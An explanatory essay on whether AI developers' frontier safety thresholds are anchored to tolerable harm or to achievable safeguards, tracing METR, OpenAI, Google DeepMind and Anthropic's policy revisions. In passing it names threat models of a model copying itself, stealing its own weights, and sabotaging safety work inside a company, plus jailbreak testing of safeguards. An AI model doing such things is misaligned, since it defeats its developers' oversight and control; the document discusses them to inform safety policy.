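# Do AI developers' safety thresholds follow tolerable harm or achievable safeguards?

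## What does it mean to anchor a safety threshold to harm or to feasibility?

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy that states when the risks from its most capable models become severe enough to call for stronger safeguards or a halt. These risks are mostly catastrophic, such as help with making biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research faster than people can supervise it. METR, a research organisation, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. By December 2025, twelve developers had one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

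At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to name thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies could define those thresholds by what a model can do, by estimates of risk, by the safeguards in place or by other factors. So the companies agreed to set limits without agreeing on what to base them on. A developer could anchor its threshold to harm by deciding how much harm is tolerable and refusing to go past that point. Or it could anchor its threshold to feasibility by working out how much protection it can build, building it, and accepting the risk that remains.

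### The parts of a framework

A typical framework describes a level of ability (the capability threshold), the safeguards a developer must have in place once a model reaches it, and a test for accepting the remaining risk. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it gives a novice with basic technical training enough help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then requires security controls against theft of the model, and safeguards against misuse before any release outside the company. The test is whether these measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI does not define "sufficiently" by any probability of that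 harm.

The parts of a framework can have different anchors, and in practice they often do, so whether it follows harm or feasibility depends on which part is meant. Meta bases its triggers on harm, specifically whether a model would uniquely enable a scenario that ends in catastrophe. Yet at its highest risk level, Meta promises protection against hacking only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", as quoted by METR. Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for each of its Critical Capability Levels (its name for capability thresholds), but it also accepts security that matches what other developers apply to similar models.

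Security needs its own scale because a thief who copies a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) can remove its other safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research institute RAND, defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by how capable an attacker the developer can stop. The FAR.AI talk *Security* describes SL1 as stopping amateurs, SL3 as stopping cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and SL5 as stopping a state that has made the developer a priority target.

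A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, whereas a risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Developers nearly always publish capability thresholds because ability is easier to measure than risk, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains in its *Issue Brief*. The two are easily confused, and OpenAI's first framework called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds". Describing a terrible outcome beside a capability does not anchor the threshold to harm, because without a likelihood readers cannot tell how much risk the threshold allows. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that was.

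### The anchors in symbols

Let R(c, m) be the risk from a model of capability c under safeguards m. Risk combines likelihood and severity, but when only one kind of disaster is being considered, R can be the yearly chance of that disaster. Risk managers call the risk with no safeguards, R(c, 0), inherent risk. The risk that remains under m is the residual risk. M is the set of all safeguards available to the developer.

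A harm anchor fixes a limit R\* in advance, and R\* does not depend on what M contains. The developer may go ahead only if some m in M brings R(c, m) down to R\* or below. Aviation regulators use this kind of anchor. In the United States, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, and this limit applies even if an aircraft maker's best design falls short of it.

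A feasibility anchor starts from M, the set of available safeguards. The developer must use the m that minimizes R(c, m), and may then proceed whatever the remaining risk. "Available" normally means that the developer can bear the expense and delay, so M grows with money and patience as well as with technology. Regulators use a feasibility anchor when they treat a risk as acceptable once the operator uses the best available technology.

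The two rules also require different information. To apply a harm anchor, developers have to estimate R as a quantity, and to turn R\* into a capability threshold they also need a model of how capabilities lead to harm. A feasibility anchor requires only a ranking of safeguards from worse to better. This difference matters a good deal for AI, where Koessler and colleagues judged risk estimates still highly unreliable, but it doesn't settle whether a feasibility anchor is justified.

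Under the competitor anchor, a developer accepts a risk because rivals run one at least as large. It may go ahead if R(c, m) is no greater than R(c′, m′), where c′ and m′ belong to someone else's model. European transport regulation has a similar principle, that a new system must add no more risk than the existing state of the art. AI developers more often argue from marginal risk, the risk that one model adds to what other AI systems already pose. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found no agreed baseline for that comparison. Developers variously use human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. When the baseline is the latest batch of releases, total risk can rise even if each new model adds only a little and no developer exceeds a limit.

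OpenAI's framework contains a clause of this kind. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a line about what OpenAI would do if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks the company down for making the residual risk it tolerates depend on how much other companies tolerate.

### Cost-benefit balancing and ALARP

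Rules that put a dollar value on safety fall between the pure forms. Suppose the developer values avoiding one catastrophe at V dollars. Moving from safeguards m to a stricter set m′ then brings a yearly benefit of V × [R(c, m) − R(c, m′)]. Under cost-benefit balancing, the developer adopts the stricter safeguards if they add less than that to its costs, and releases the model if its benefits exceed the cost of the safeguards plus the remaining expected harm. This rule can forbid a release, but it sets no fixed limit on risk, so a useful enough model will pass at any level of risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a balancing step in which the company commits to explaining, in regular Risk Reports, whether corresponding benefits justify the risks it has identified. Ziosi and colleagues think cost-benefit balancing is a poor fit for frontier AI because the uncertainty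 is high and many of the harms are hard to price.

"As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, comes from British health and safety law of 1974 and has since spread to nuclear power, shipping and aerospace. It usually has two risk limits. Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Below the lower limit, the operator doesn't have to reduce the risk further. In between, the operator must keep cutting the risk until the cost of the next cut is "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. For British nuclear plants, the yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

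So ALARP is a harm anchor at the top with something close to a feasibility anchor below it. How close depends on g, the multiple of the next safeguard's benefit that an operator must be willing to spend on it. Cost-benefit balancing sets g at 1, and ALARP sets it well above 1. A pure feasibility anchor in effect makes g infinite, so spending is limited only by what safeguards exist and what the developer can afford. Critics complain that ALARP is vague, and most of the vagueness is in g, since "grossly" does not specify a number.

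### An invented example

Suppose society will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and a new model without safeguards would create a 1 in 100 chance. The developer would have to cut the risk 100-fold to meet that limit.

In the first case, the best safeguards anyone can build cut the risk 20-fold, to 5 in 10,000, which is still five times the limit. A harm anchor forbids release, while a feasibility anchor allows it because the developer has done everything it could.

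In the second case, better safeguards are available and cut the risk 200-fold, leaving a residual risk of 5 in 100,000, half the limit. The developer could drop some of these safeguards and still meet the harm anchor, as long as the rest cut the risk at least 100-fold. The feasibility anchor is now the stricter rule because it still requires the full 200-fold cut.

The table adds two more rules. For the competitor anchor, the assumption is that a rival has already released an equally capable model with safeguards that cut the risk 20-fold. For ALARP, the assumed upper limit is 1 in 10,000 and the assumed lower limit is well below 5 in 100,000.

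| Rule | Best safeguards cut risk 20-fold | Best safeguards cut risk 200-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Harm anchor | No release | Release with any cut of 100-fold or more |
| Feasibility anchor | Release with the 20-fold cut | Release only with the 200-fold cut |
| Competitor anchor | Release with the 20-fold cut | Release with a 20-fold cut, although better safeguards exist |
| ALARP | No release | Release with at least a 100-fold cut, and more unless the cost is grossly disproportionate |

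The rules also differ in how much they require a developer to spend. Going from a 100-fold to a 200-fold cut lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by 5 in 100,000. If a catastrophe would cost a trillion dollars, that step is worth 50 million dollars a year. A harm-anchored developer need not spend anything on it. Cost-benefit balancing justifies spending up to 50 million, ALARP with g set at 10 would require up to 500 million, and a feasibility-anchored developer spends as much as it can afford.

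Which anchor is stricter therefore depends on how safeguards compare with capability, and that can change. Suppose the next model is capable enough that its unmitigated risk is 1 in 10. Meeting the limit now requires a 1,000-fold cut, but the safeguards still cut risk only 200-fold, to 5 in 10,000, so the harm anchor forbids release again. Under the feasibility anchor, the developer still complies by keeping the same safeguards, even though the risk has risen tenfold.

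The exact numbers also make the harm anchor look better than it is, because nobody knows R this precisely. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, a careful developer would aim for 1 in 100,000 to be confident of 1 in 10,000, and the 200-fold safeguards would then fall short in the second case too. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for this sort of safety margin, but Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave it out.

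### Four tests for a framework

If a developer in the second case releases its model with the full 200-fold cut, it satisfies both anchors, so an outsider cannot tell from the release alone which one it follows. The anchors lead to different decisions only in certain situations, and four questions identify them.

1. Does the framework state a tolerable level of harm? A harm anchor needs a likelihood as well as a severity, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm supplies only the severity. A precise figure may also be a figure for something else. xAI, for instance, will deploy a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. That limits the model's behaviour, and how much harm a rate of 1 in 20 would permit is a separate calculation.

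2. What happens if safeguards fall short? A harm-anchored developer stops, and a feasibility-anchored one goes ahead with the best it has. Microsoft has promised to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", which points towards harm, though Microsoft itself judges what is sufficient. OpenAI's guidelines for its higher threshold, Critical, call for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that would be adequate. That rule is no longer hypothetical: in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, the company reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra may meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

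3. What reasons does the developer give when a limit moves? New evidence about danger suggests a harm anchor, difficulty in complying suggests feasibility, and the conduct of rivals suggests a competitor anchor. Anthropic's record of changes has all of these. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter one had crowded out more thorough testing. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard must stop, arguing that the threats in question did not warrant protection against them. And in February 2026 it turned some of its own commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, a change that GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes, on the ground that a developer that paused alone might leave the world less safe. A stated reason may not be the operative one, so the timing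 of a change counts as evidence too.

4. Does the limit tighten when better safeguards appear? Under a feasibility anchor it must. Under a harm anchor it need not, provided that the old safeguards still keep the risk below R\*. Anthropic has a partial rule of this kind: if a competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay a model to do so. The trigger there is a rival's practice, so the rule borrows from the competitor anchor as well, in this instance to raise the standard.

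Some frameworks may be unclear on all of these questions. A developer that doesn't specify how much harm is tolerable, leaves the final decision to its executives when safeguards fall short, and has no obligation to adopt better ones when they become available has anchored its threshold to neither harm nor feasibility. The threshold only determines when the executives must make a decision.

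## How were the first AI safety thresholds chosen?

METR, which introduced the idea of these policies, defined their thresholds in terms of safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's first policy, describes a policy in which a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its "current protective measures" and does not scale its models past that level until the measures improve.

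In the symbols used above, METR's limit is the highest capability c for which R(c, m) stays at or below R\*, where m is the developer's current protection. This can look like a feasibility anchor because the limit rises as safeguards improve, but the tolerable risk stays the same. A developer whose safeguards lag has to wait, possibly for a very long time. For AI that could cause human extinction, METR suggested that a policy might commit its developer to an indefinite pause. METR gave no value for R\* and used only the word "safely" in its place.

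METR illustrated the rule with bioweapons. If a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work, its developer would have to make sure that no user could get this help and that no malicious actor could steal the weights. If the developer couldn't keep users from getting the help, it would have to keep the model out of use, even inside the company. If it couldn't rule out theft, it would secure the weights as well as it could and stop developing such models until its security was good enough.

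There was also an exception for a developer that thought other companies' scaling was unacceptably dangerous. If it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation, it might in some scenarios continue scaling, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the state that its own scaling was no longer safe. The competitor anchor was therefore there from the start, but with a condition that few companies would want to meet.

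### The three founding texts

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, with advice from METR. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December, and Google DeepMind (2024) published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three documents covered biological weapons, so their triggers for that risk are easy to compare.

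| Developer | Trigger for biology | Reason for that level | If safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | Access "would substantially increase the risk" of deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks | Below this level, a model's dangerous answers add little to a search engine or are too unreliable to use | Pause training; no deployment |
| OpenAI, "high" | "Anyone with basic training in a relevant field" could create a threat | Far more people could make such weapons, and biological and chemical ones need fewer materials | No deployment until safeguards bring the score down to "medium" |
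| Google DeepMind, amateur enablement | A non-expert gets significant help to develop known biological threats | Non-experts lack the knowledge, and a model could supply it | Hold deployment or development, or add further protocols |

Anthropic set a numerical threshold for its other ASL-3 trigger, early signs that a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. It listed five sample tasks, such as writing a simple computer worm driven by a language model, each meant to take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task by succeeding once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold by passing half the tasks. Anthropic justified both numbers as cautious, because engineers could probably improve a model that succeeds a tenth of the time, and a model would reach the 50% mark before it was actually dangerous. Neither number came from an estimate of how much harm a self-copying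 model would do.

OpenAI sorted risks into cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy and CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). It defined four levels for each, from "low" to "critical", and gave a "rationale for threshold" for every level. Many of the rationales concern what attackers lack. In cybersecurity, a model reached "high" if, for example, it could find and develop high-value exploits against hardened targets without human help. OpenAI reasoned that such exploits are scarce, whereas attackers can already buy weaker ones cheaply, so only a model that could develop the scarce ones would remove an obstacle for attackers. It called its levels from "medium" up "speculative".

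Google DeepMind set seven Critical Capability Levels. It identified the main paths by which a model could cause harm and defined each level as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to do so. One level was a model that could greatly speed up AI research, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress at a leading laboratory. The company worried that such a model, if mismanaged, could help malicious actors build advanced AI of their own. This worry is a reason to have a threshold for AI research, but it would equally support setting the threshold at a doubling or a fivefold increase.

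### Working backwards from a catastrophe

AI developers chose these triggers through threat modelling, a technique they took from cybersecurity and national security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the developers' own account, describes two approaches. Analysts can start from a disaster and work back to the help an attacker would want from a model, or they can start from a model's abilities and ask how people might misuse them. The Forum thinks good threat modelling usually combines the two. Thresholds come from the first approach, and biology provides an example.

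The analyst first decides what counts as a catastrophe. Anthropic defined it as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model and impossible without it. OpenAI used the same financial threshold but originally referred only to severe harm to, or the death of, "many individuals". Its 2025 framework changed this to thousands of people. Google DeepMind described severity in words, such as "an incident of high severity". For comparison, the Forum cites Britain's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds in damage. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for deaths are close to that, and their financial thresholds are roughly ten times higher.

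The analyst then traces the paths that lead there. Anthropic planned to specify who might attack, their goals, methods and targets, and how likely and damaging each attack would be. Anthropic did consider likelihood at this stage, but used it to decide which threats to work on first.

Most people lack something they would need to follow any of these paths, and the analyst has to identify what it is. For biological weapons, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) lists the stages where attackers get stuck: coming up with a workable idea, acquiring materials and equipment, designing the weapon and fixing failed protocols, and releasing it. The threshold is the point at which a model would supply enough of what is missing. By May 2025, the Forum's six members with frameworks had all set a threshold at nearly the same point, a model that significantly helps people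 with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat.

The six companies reached the same answer partly by discussing it with one another through the Forum, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right than six separate analyses would be.

Finally, the developer needs tests that give warning before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's first policy called for testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. Anthropic aimed to have the tests trigger about a sixfold increase short of the threshold. If a model narrowly avoided triggering them in one round, its effective compute could then increase fourfold before the next round and still be below the threshold. Google DeepMind planned to test after every sixfold increase, also with a buffer.

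### What the method leaves open

Safeguards play almost no part in these steps. The analyst asks what would be dangerous, and only afterwards whether anyone can protect against it. This evidence suggests that the first triggers were based on potential harm. One exception is OpenAI's "critical" level for autonomy, which a model could reach by stealing its own weights "under current prevailing security", so better security would make that trigger harder to reach.

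A harm anchor also needs a tolerable likelihood, but the method doesn't produce one. Anthropic came close to saying so in an appendix. It intended to look for capabilities that would raise a threat "past an unacceptable threshold", but it listed "what increase in risk is meaningful" among the questions on which there was fundamental disagreement.

A hypothetical example shows how much this omits. Suppose a model makes a novice's attempt at a pandemic weapon ten times more likely to succeed, raising the chance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. If one person a year tries, the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. If a hundred people try, it is about 1 in 100. A threshold set at "significant" uplift treats these cases alike because the uplift and severity are the same, even though the risk differs a hundredfold. The Forum also concedes that developers must use their own judgement about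 what "significant" means. It adds that an attacker who has the information may still lack a laboratory and dangerous materials, so developers should treat the biology threshold mainly as a signal to investigate further or add safeguards.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives mostly practical reasons for leaving likelihood out of the thresholds. Aviation regulators can set a permitted rate of catastrophic failure because they have accident data and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have no such history, expect kinds of failure that nobody has seen, and cannot easily model how society would react. The Forum also thinks that a limit on risk involves value judgements which many parties should discuss. The practical reasons are good reasons not to publish a precise figure, but weaker reasons not to publish a range, since a company that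 calls an increase in risk unacceptable must already have some rough idea of its size.

In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) tried to work out what likelihood of harm Anthropic's levels implied. They found that the maximum likelihood other industries and their regulators tolerate for accidents that kill 1,000 people or more ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year. Anthropic had guessed that ASL-4 might begin when AI became the primary source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues read this as AI adding at least as much risk as everything else combined. One estimate puts the existing risk of a biological catastrophe at about 1 in 100 a year, so the trigger would be a hundred times the most lenient limit. The comparison is harsh because the trigger marks the risk before safeguards, while the public would face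 the risk after them. The estimate of existing risk is also very uncertain, but nothing in Anthropic's policy rules the figure out. Anderson-Samways and colleagues recommended replacing the relative test with an absolute one.

OpenAI's levels drew a similar objection within a day. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the concern that a system could plausibly kill everyone without reaching "critical" in any category. OpenAI had not stated a likelihood of harm, so it could defend "critical" as a description of something terrible, but not as the point where the risk became too high.

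The first thresholds also needed a baseline for measuring how much help a model gives. Anthropic chose search engines and textbooks and expressly excluded other companies' language models, to avoid "a race to the bottom". If a rival's model posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's model to pose one. Anthropic allowed one exception, for a case in which a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

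### The analogy with biosafety levels

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for dangerous biological materials. A biosafety level is a set of precautions, and the danger of the organism determines which set a laboratory needs. A laboratory without those precautions is not supposed to work with the organism. Anthropic likewise based the required precautions on how dangerous a model could be, and promised to pause whenever it could scale its models faster than it could meet those requirements.

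Following the analogy at later levels meant requiring safeguards that nobody yet had. Anthropic's sketch for ASL-4 included stronger security than the best technology companies had, enough to make theft prohibitively expensive even for a state helped by many employees and the model itself. It also included an "affirmative case" that the model would not try to undermine the company's safety measures. Anthropic said when it announced the policy that ASL-4 might require methods that were still unsolved research problems. Google DeepMind likewise described a top level of deployment safeguards that would prevent users from accessing a dangerous capability at all, and said that how to achieve this was an open research problem.

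A company that set thresholds by feasibility would be unlikely to write down requirements it had no idea how to meet, so these passages are some of the best evidence that the early frameworks were based on tolerable harm. But they committed Anthropic to little at the time, since it labelled its sketch a guess that would probably change a lot, and no model was near ASL-4 in 2023. The ASL-2 safeguards, which were in force, were largely things the company already did or had promised the White House that July. ASL-3 was in between, with requirements that Anthropic expected to be "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two.

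The analogy fails at the highest levels. The top biosafety levels cover existing pathogens, so regulators know what the precautions must contain. Anthropic had to plan for models that nobody had built, which it compared to building an aeroplane while flying it. It therefore promised only to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and each later level by the time it reached the one before. That was sensible given how little anyone knew, but it meant that the company would write each set of requirements shortly before having to meet them, when it could see how burdensome strict ones would be.

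### The Seoul commitments

Four days after Google DeepMind published its framework, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were among the sixteen companies that agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promised to set thresholds for "intolerable" risk and explain how they had chosen them. They would go ahead with a model only if they judged that the residual risk would stay below the thresholds. If no safeguards could achieve that, they would not develop or deploy the model. These commitments match the harm anchor defined above almost exactly.

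What the companies had published only partly matched the promise. Residual risk can't be kept below a threshold that describes an ability, because risk and ability are different quantities. OpenAI had the neatest workaround. It planned to run the same tests on a model with its safeguards switched on, and to deploy the model only if the result was "medium" or lower. In the CBRN category, "medium" meant giving existing experts meaningfully better help towards a known weapon, so OpenAI had in effect described the remaining danger it would accept, though without a probability. Anthropic's test was that world-class experts should fail to extract seriously dangerous help from an ASL-3 model after at least dozens of hours of trying in each area. That standard is demanding, but it limits what testers find and doesn't measure how often real attackers would succeed.

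Google DeepMind came closest to stating a likelihood of harm, but it also committed to the least. One of its levels of deployment safeguards aimed at "keeping numbers of incidents below a prespecified amount", which is a limit on harm with the number left unstated. The company had not yet decided which safeguards each capability level would require. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, wrote that the company's response to a dangerous capability should take into account "the overall balance of benefits and risks", which is closer to cost-benefit balancing than to a fixed limit. *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized the document for containing no commitments and expressed hope that the company had merely rushed it out before the summit.

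The promised explanations also left out how much danger is too much. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already given a reason for each of their levels, but those reasons covered only why an ability is dangerous. Governments might have supplied the missing limit. At the end of the summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*. In June 2025, more than a year later, the Frontier Model Forum still listed the acceptable level of risk as an open question, and wrote that answering it would take public debate as well as technical work.

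## How did Anthropic's thresholds and required safeguards change?

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was still in force in November 2026, includes a changelog with reasons for most of the changes. Through the first three revisions, Anthropic kept its central promise not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards held the risk to an acceptable level. From the fourth revision, in February 2026, it no longer promised to hold back regardless of what its rivals did.

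### October 2024: a trigger becomes a checkpoint

In version 2.0, Anthropic turned its 2023 trigger for self-copying models into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more tests and faster work on safeguards, but would no longer automatically require the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic said it had chosen the original level to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer believed models at that level needed ASL-3 protection.

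The capability level of the checkpoint hardly changed. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it is the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours, the same length as the sample tasks of 2023. Under the changed obligation, Anthropic would "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 security standard by the time a model reached the checkpoint. Anthropic gave a reason based on harm, but cited only a change of view, not a new finding about the threat.

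Anthropic also gave up its fixed tests, which had a sixfold buffer. Instead, it would make a case that a model was far enough below the threshold, using informal estimates of how much further work might improve the model. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that nobody could yet predict the right buffer with confidence.

On the same day, Anthropic disclosed several ways in which it had fallen short of the old rules. Its latest evaluations were three days past the three-month deadline, and version 2.0 lengthened the interval to six months. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and version 2.0 dropped the buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible for the three-day delay. But in both cases it relaxed a rule it had just failed to meet. That failure is a feasibility reason for the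 change, although the difficulty was in testing models rather than in safeguarding them.

In the last large change that October, Anthropic replaced its list of specific ASL-3 safeguards with the results that safeguards had to achieve. Protections against misuse had to withstand persistent attempts to get round them, and the model's weights had to be highly protected against non-state attackers. Systems open to the general public still had to withstand intensive attempts by testers to break them, but access controls and monitoring were enough for internal use and for sufficiently trusted customers.

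Anthropic wanted the flexibility to change its methods as it learned. An outcome standard is tied more closely to tolerable harm than a checklist is, because a developer has to improve its safeguards when attackers get better. It is also harder for outsiders to check, because the company decides what counts as withstanding an attack.

### March and May 2025: the approach to ASL-3

Anthropic made its next two revisions in the two months before it first activated ASL-3 safeguards. On March 31, 2025, it added a second weapons threshold, CBRN-4. The existing threshold, CBRN-3, covered models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. CBRN-4 covered models that substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state, for example by designing new weapons. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 safeguards, which it planned to explain later. It also split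 its threshold for AI research into a lower and a higher level.

In the same revision, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define each safety level by the time it reached the level below. It reasoned that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in discrete levels, so it made more sense to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That is a reasonable point about capabilities, but the 2023 promise would have come due within weeks, when Anthropic reached ASL-3, and the company never fully defined ASL-4. Anthropic kept a commitment to describe the safeguards for a threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it.

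On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard by changing a footnote. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning the most capable employees working for a foreign government. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic still placed all its models under ASL-2 on that date and activated ASL-3 before the end of the month, so it narrowed the standard at most 17 days before it had to meet it.

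Anthropic justified this with its threat models. The danger at CBRN-3 is that many people get an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. The danger at the lower AI research threshold is that a model sabotages work inside the company, which generally does not require anyone to steal the model.

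The argument about sabotage is convincing. The one about weapons is weaker, because a single insider who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded copy of the model, and Anthropic could not patch a leak as it can patch a jailbreak. Having fewer potential thieves makes a leak less likely but no less severe. Anthropic may be right about the likelihoods, but its changelog entry contains no estimate of them and no new evidence about insiders. Anthropic's stated reason for the change is about harm, but the timing suggests that the actual reason was feasibility.

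### February 2026: what Anthropic will do alone

When Anthropic published version 2.2, it believed that the safeguards it required were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". By the time it published *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it doubted this for the higher levels. For each capability threshold, the new policy lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to implement whatever other companies do, and separately those it thinks the whole industry would need to implement to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the second list unilaterally.

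Anthropic blamed a combination of three problems. First, the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are out before they finish. Anthropic had applied the safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking others to do the same.

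The second problem was that governments had moved slowly, although Anthropic had hoped they would respond as models crossed thresholds. The third was that the company could not easily meet the higher requirements by itself. It quoted the RAND report on securing model weights, which describes SL5, its highest security level, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic also repeated its worry about pausing alone, but conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

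RAND's finding that SL5 is out of reach is weaker evidence than it seems, because it does not show that SL4 is also out of reach. Anthropic had not yet specified the security it would require at its higher levels, and even the strictest row of the new table recommends security roughly in line with SL4. Anthropic used the finding only to illustrate the scale of the challenge.

Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to comply with, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Instead, it kept the demanding standard but stopped promising to meet it. The industry list is therefore still based on tolerable harm, though it sets no numerical limit. Under it, developers should make a strong argument that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. The company list is based on what is achievable, which Anthropic acknowledged when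 it described its aim as commitments that are "difficult but still achievable in the current environment".

Two new kinds of document accompany the table. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets dated goals for better safeguards, which Anthropic calls public goals rather than hard commitments. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't achieve it. Some of the goals were achievable. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched the unconventional security research projects it had planned. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October it met another goal early, with an automated system that was at least as good at finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons safeguards as all the participants in its public bug bounty programme combined. The target date had been January 2027, and Anthropic had started with only "moderate confidence" of success.

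Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on residual risk every three to six months. In each report, it must discuss whether it believes it has crossed any threshold in the table, whether it meets the matching industry standard, and whether the benefits justify the risk. This makes the gap between the two lists visible, whereas quietly weakening ASL-4 would not have. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, make the final decision.

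### One danger, two sets of safeguards

The difference between the lists is largest for novel chemical and biological weapons, the successor to CBRN-4.

| | What Anthropic will do alone | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of use | Even well-resourced teams are unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably |
| Theft of weights | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Security roughly in line with SL4, depending on the attackers |
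| Proof | No separate standard | A strong argument that attackers have not become significantly more likely to cause such a catastrophe |
| Governments | Identify the most worrying pathways and send policymakers recommendations for early detection and response | No separate measure |

In 2025 Anthropic expected this danger to require ASL-4. A year later it committed to ASL-3 protections over a wider area. Anthropic wrote that it expected to meet the industry standard for ordinary weapons and for sabotage by AI systems, but did not guarantee it. It made no such statement about novel weapons. This is the clearest case of Anthropic weakening the safeguards it required of itself while its description of the danger stayed much the same.

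Anthropic rewrote the description three months later. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help groups such as expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. In version 3.3, of May 2026, the model must be able to replace the world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whose scarcity is now the main barrier to making such weapons. A well-resourced team using the model could complete the whole process, from design to release, without recruiting one of them. Version 3.3 also lowered the required level of damage to one comparable to that of COVID-19.

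Anthropic explained that the new text would "better track the threat model of concern". The threshold now covers smaller catastrophes, but a model has to contribute much more to one to meet it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz thought it reasonable to treat a model replacing experts as the main scenario, but worried about looking only at that path. A model that made a hundred mediocre teams somewhat more capable could raise the risk without replacing any expert.

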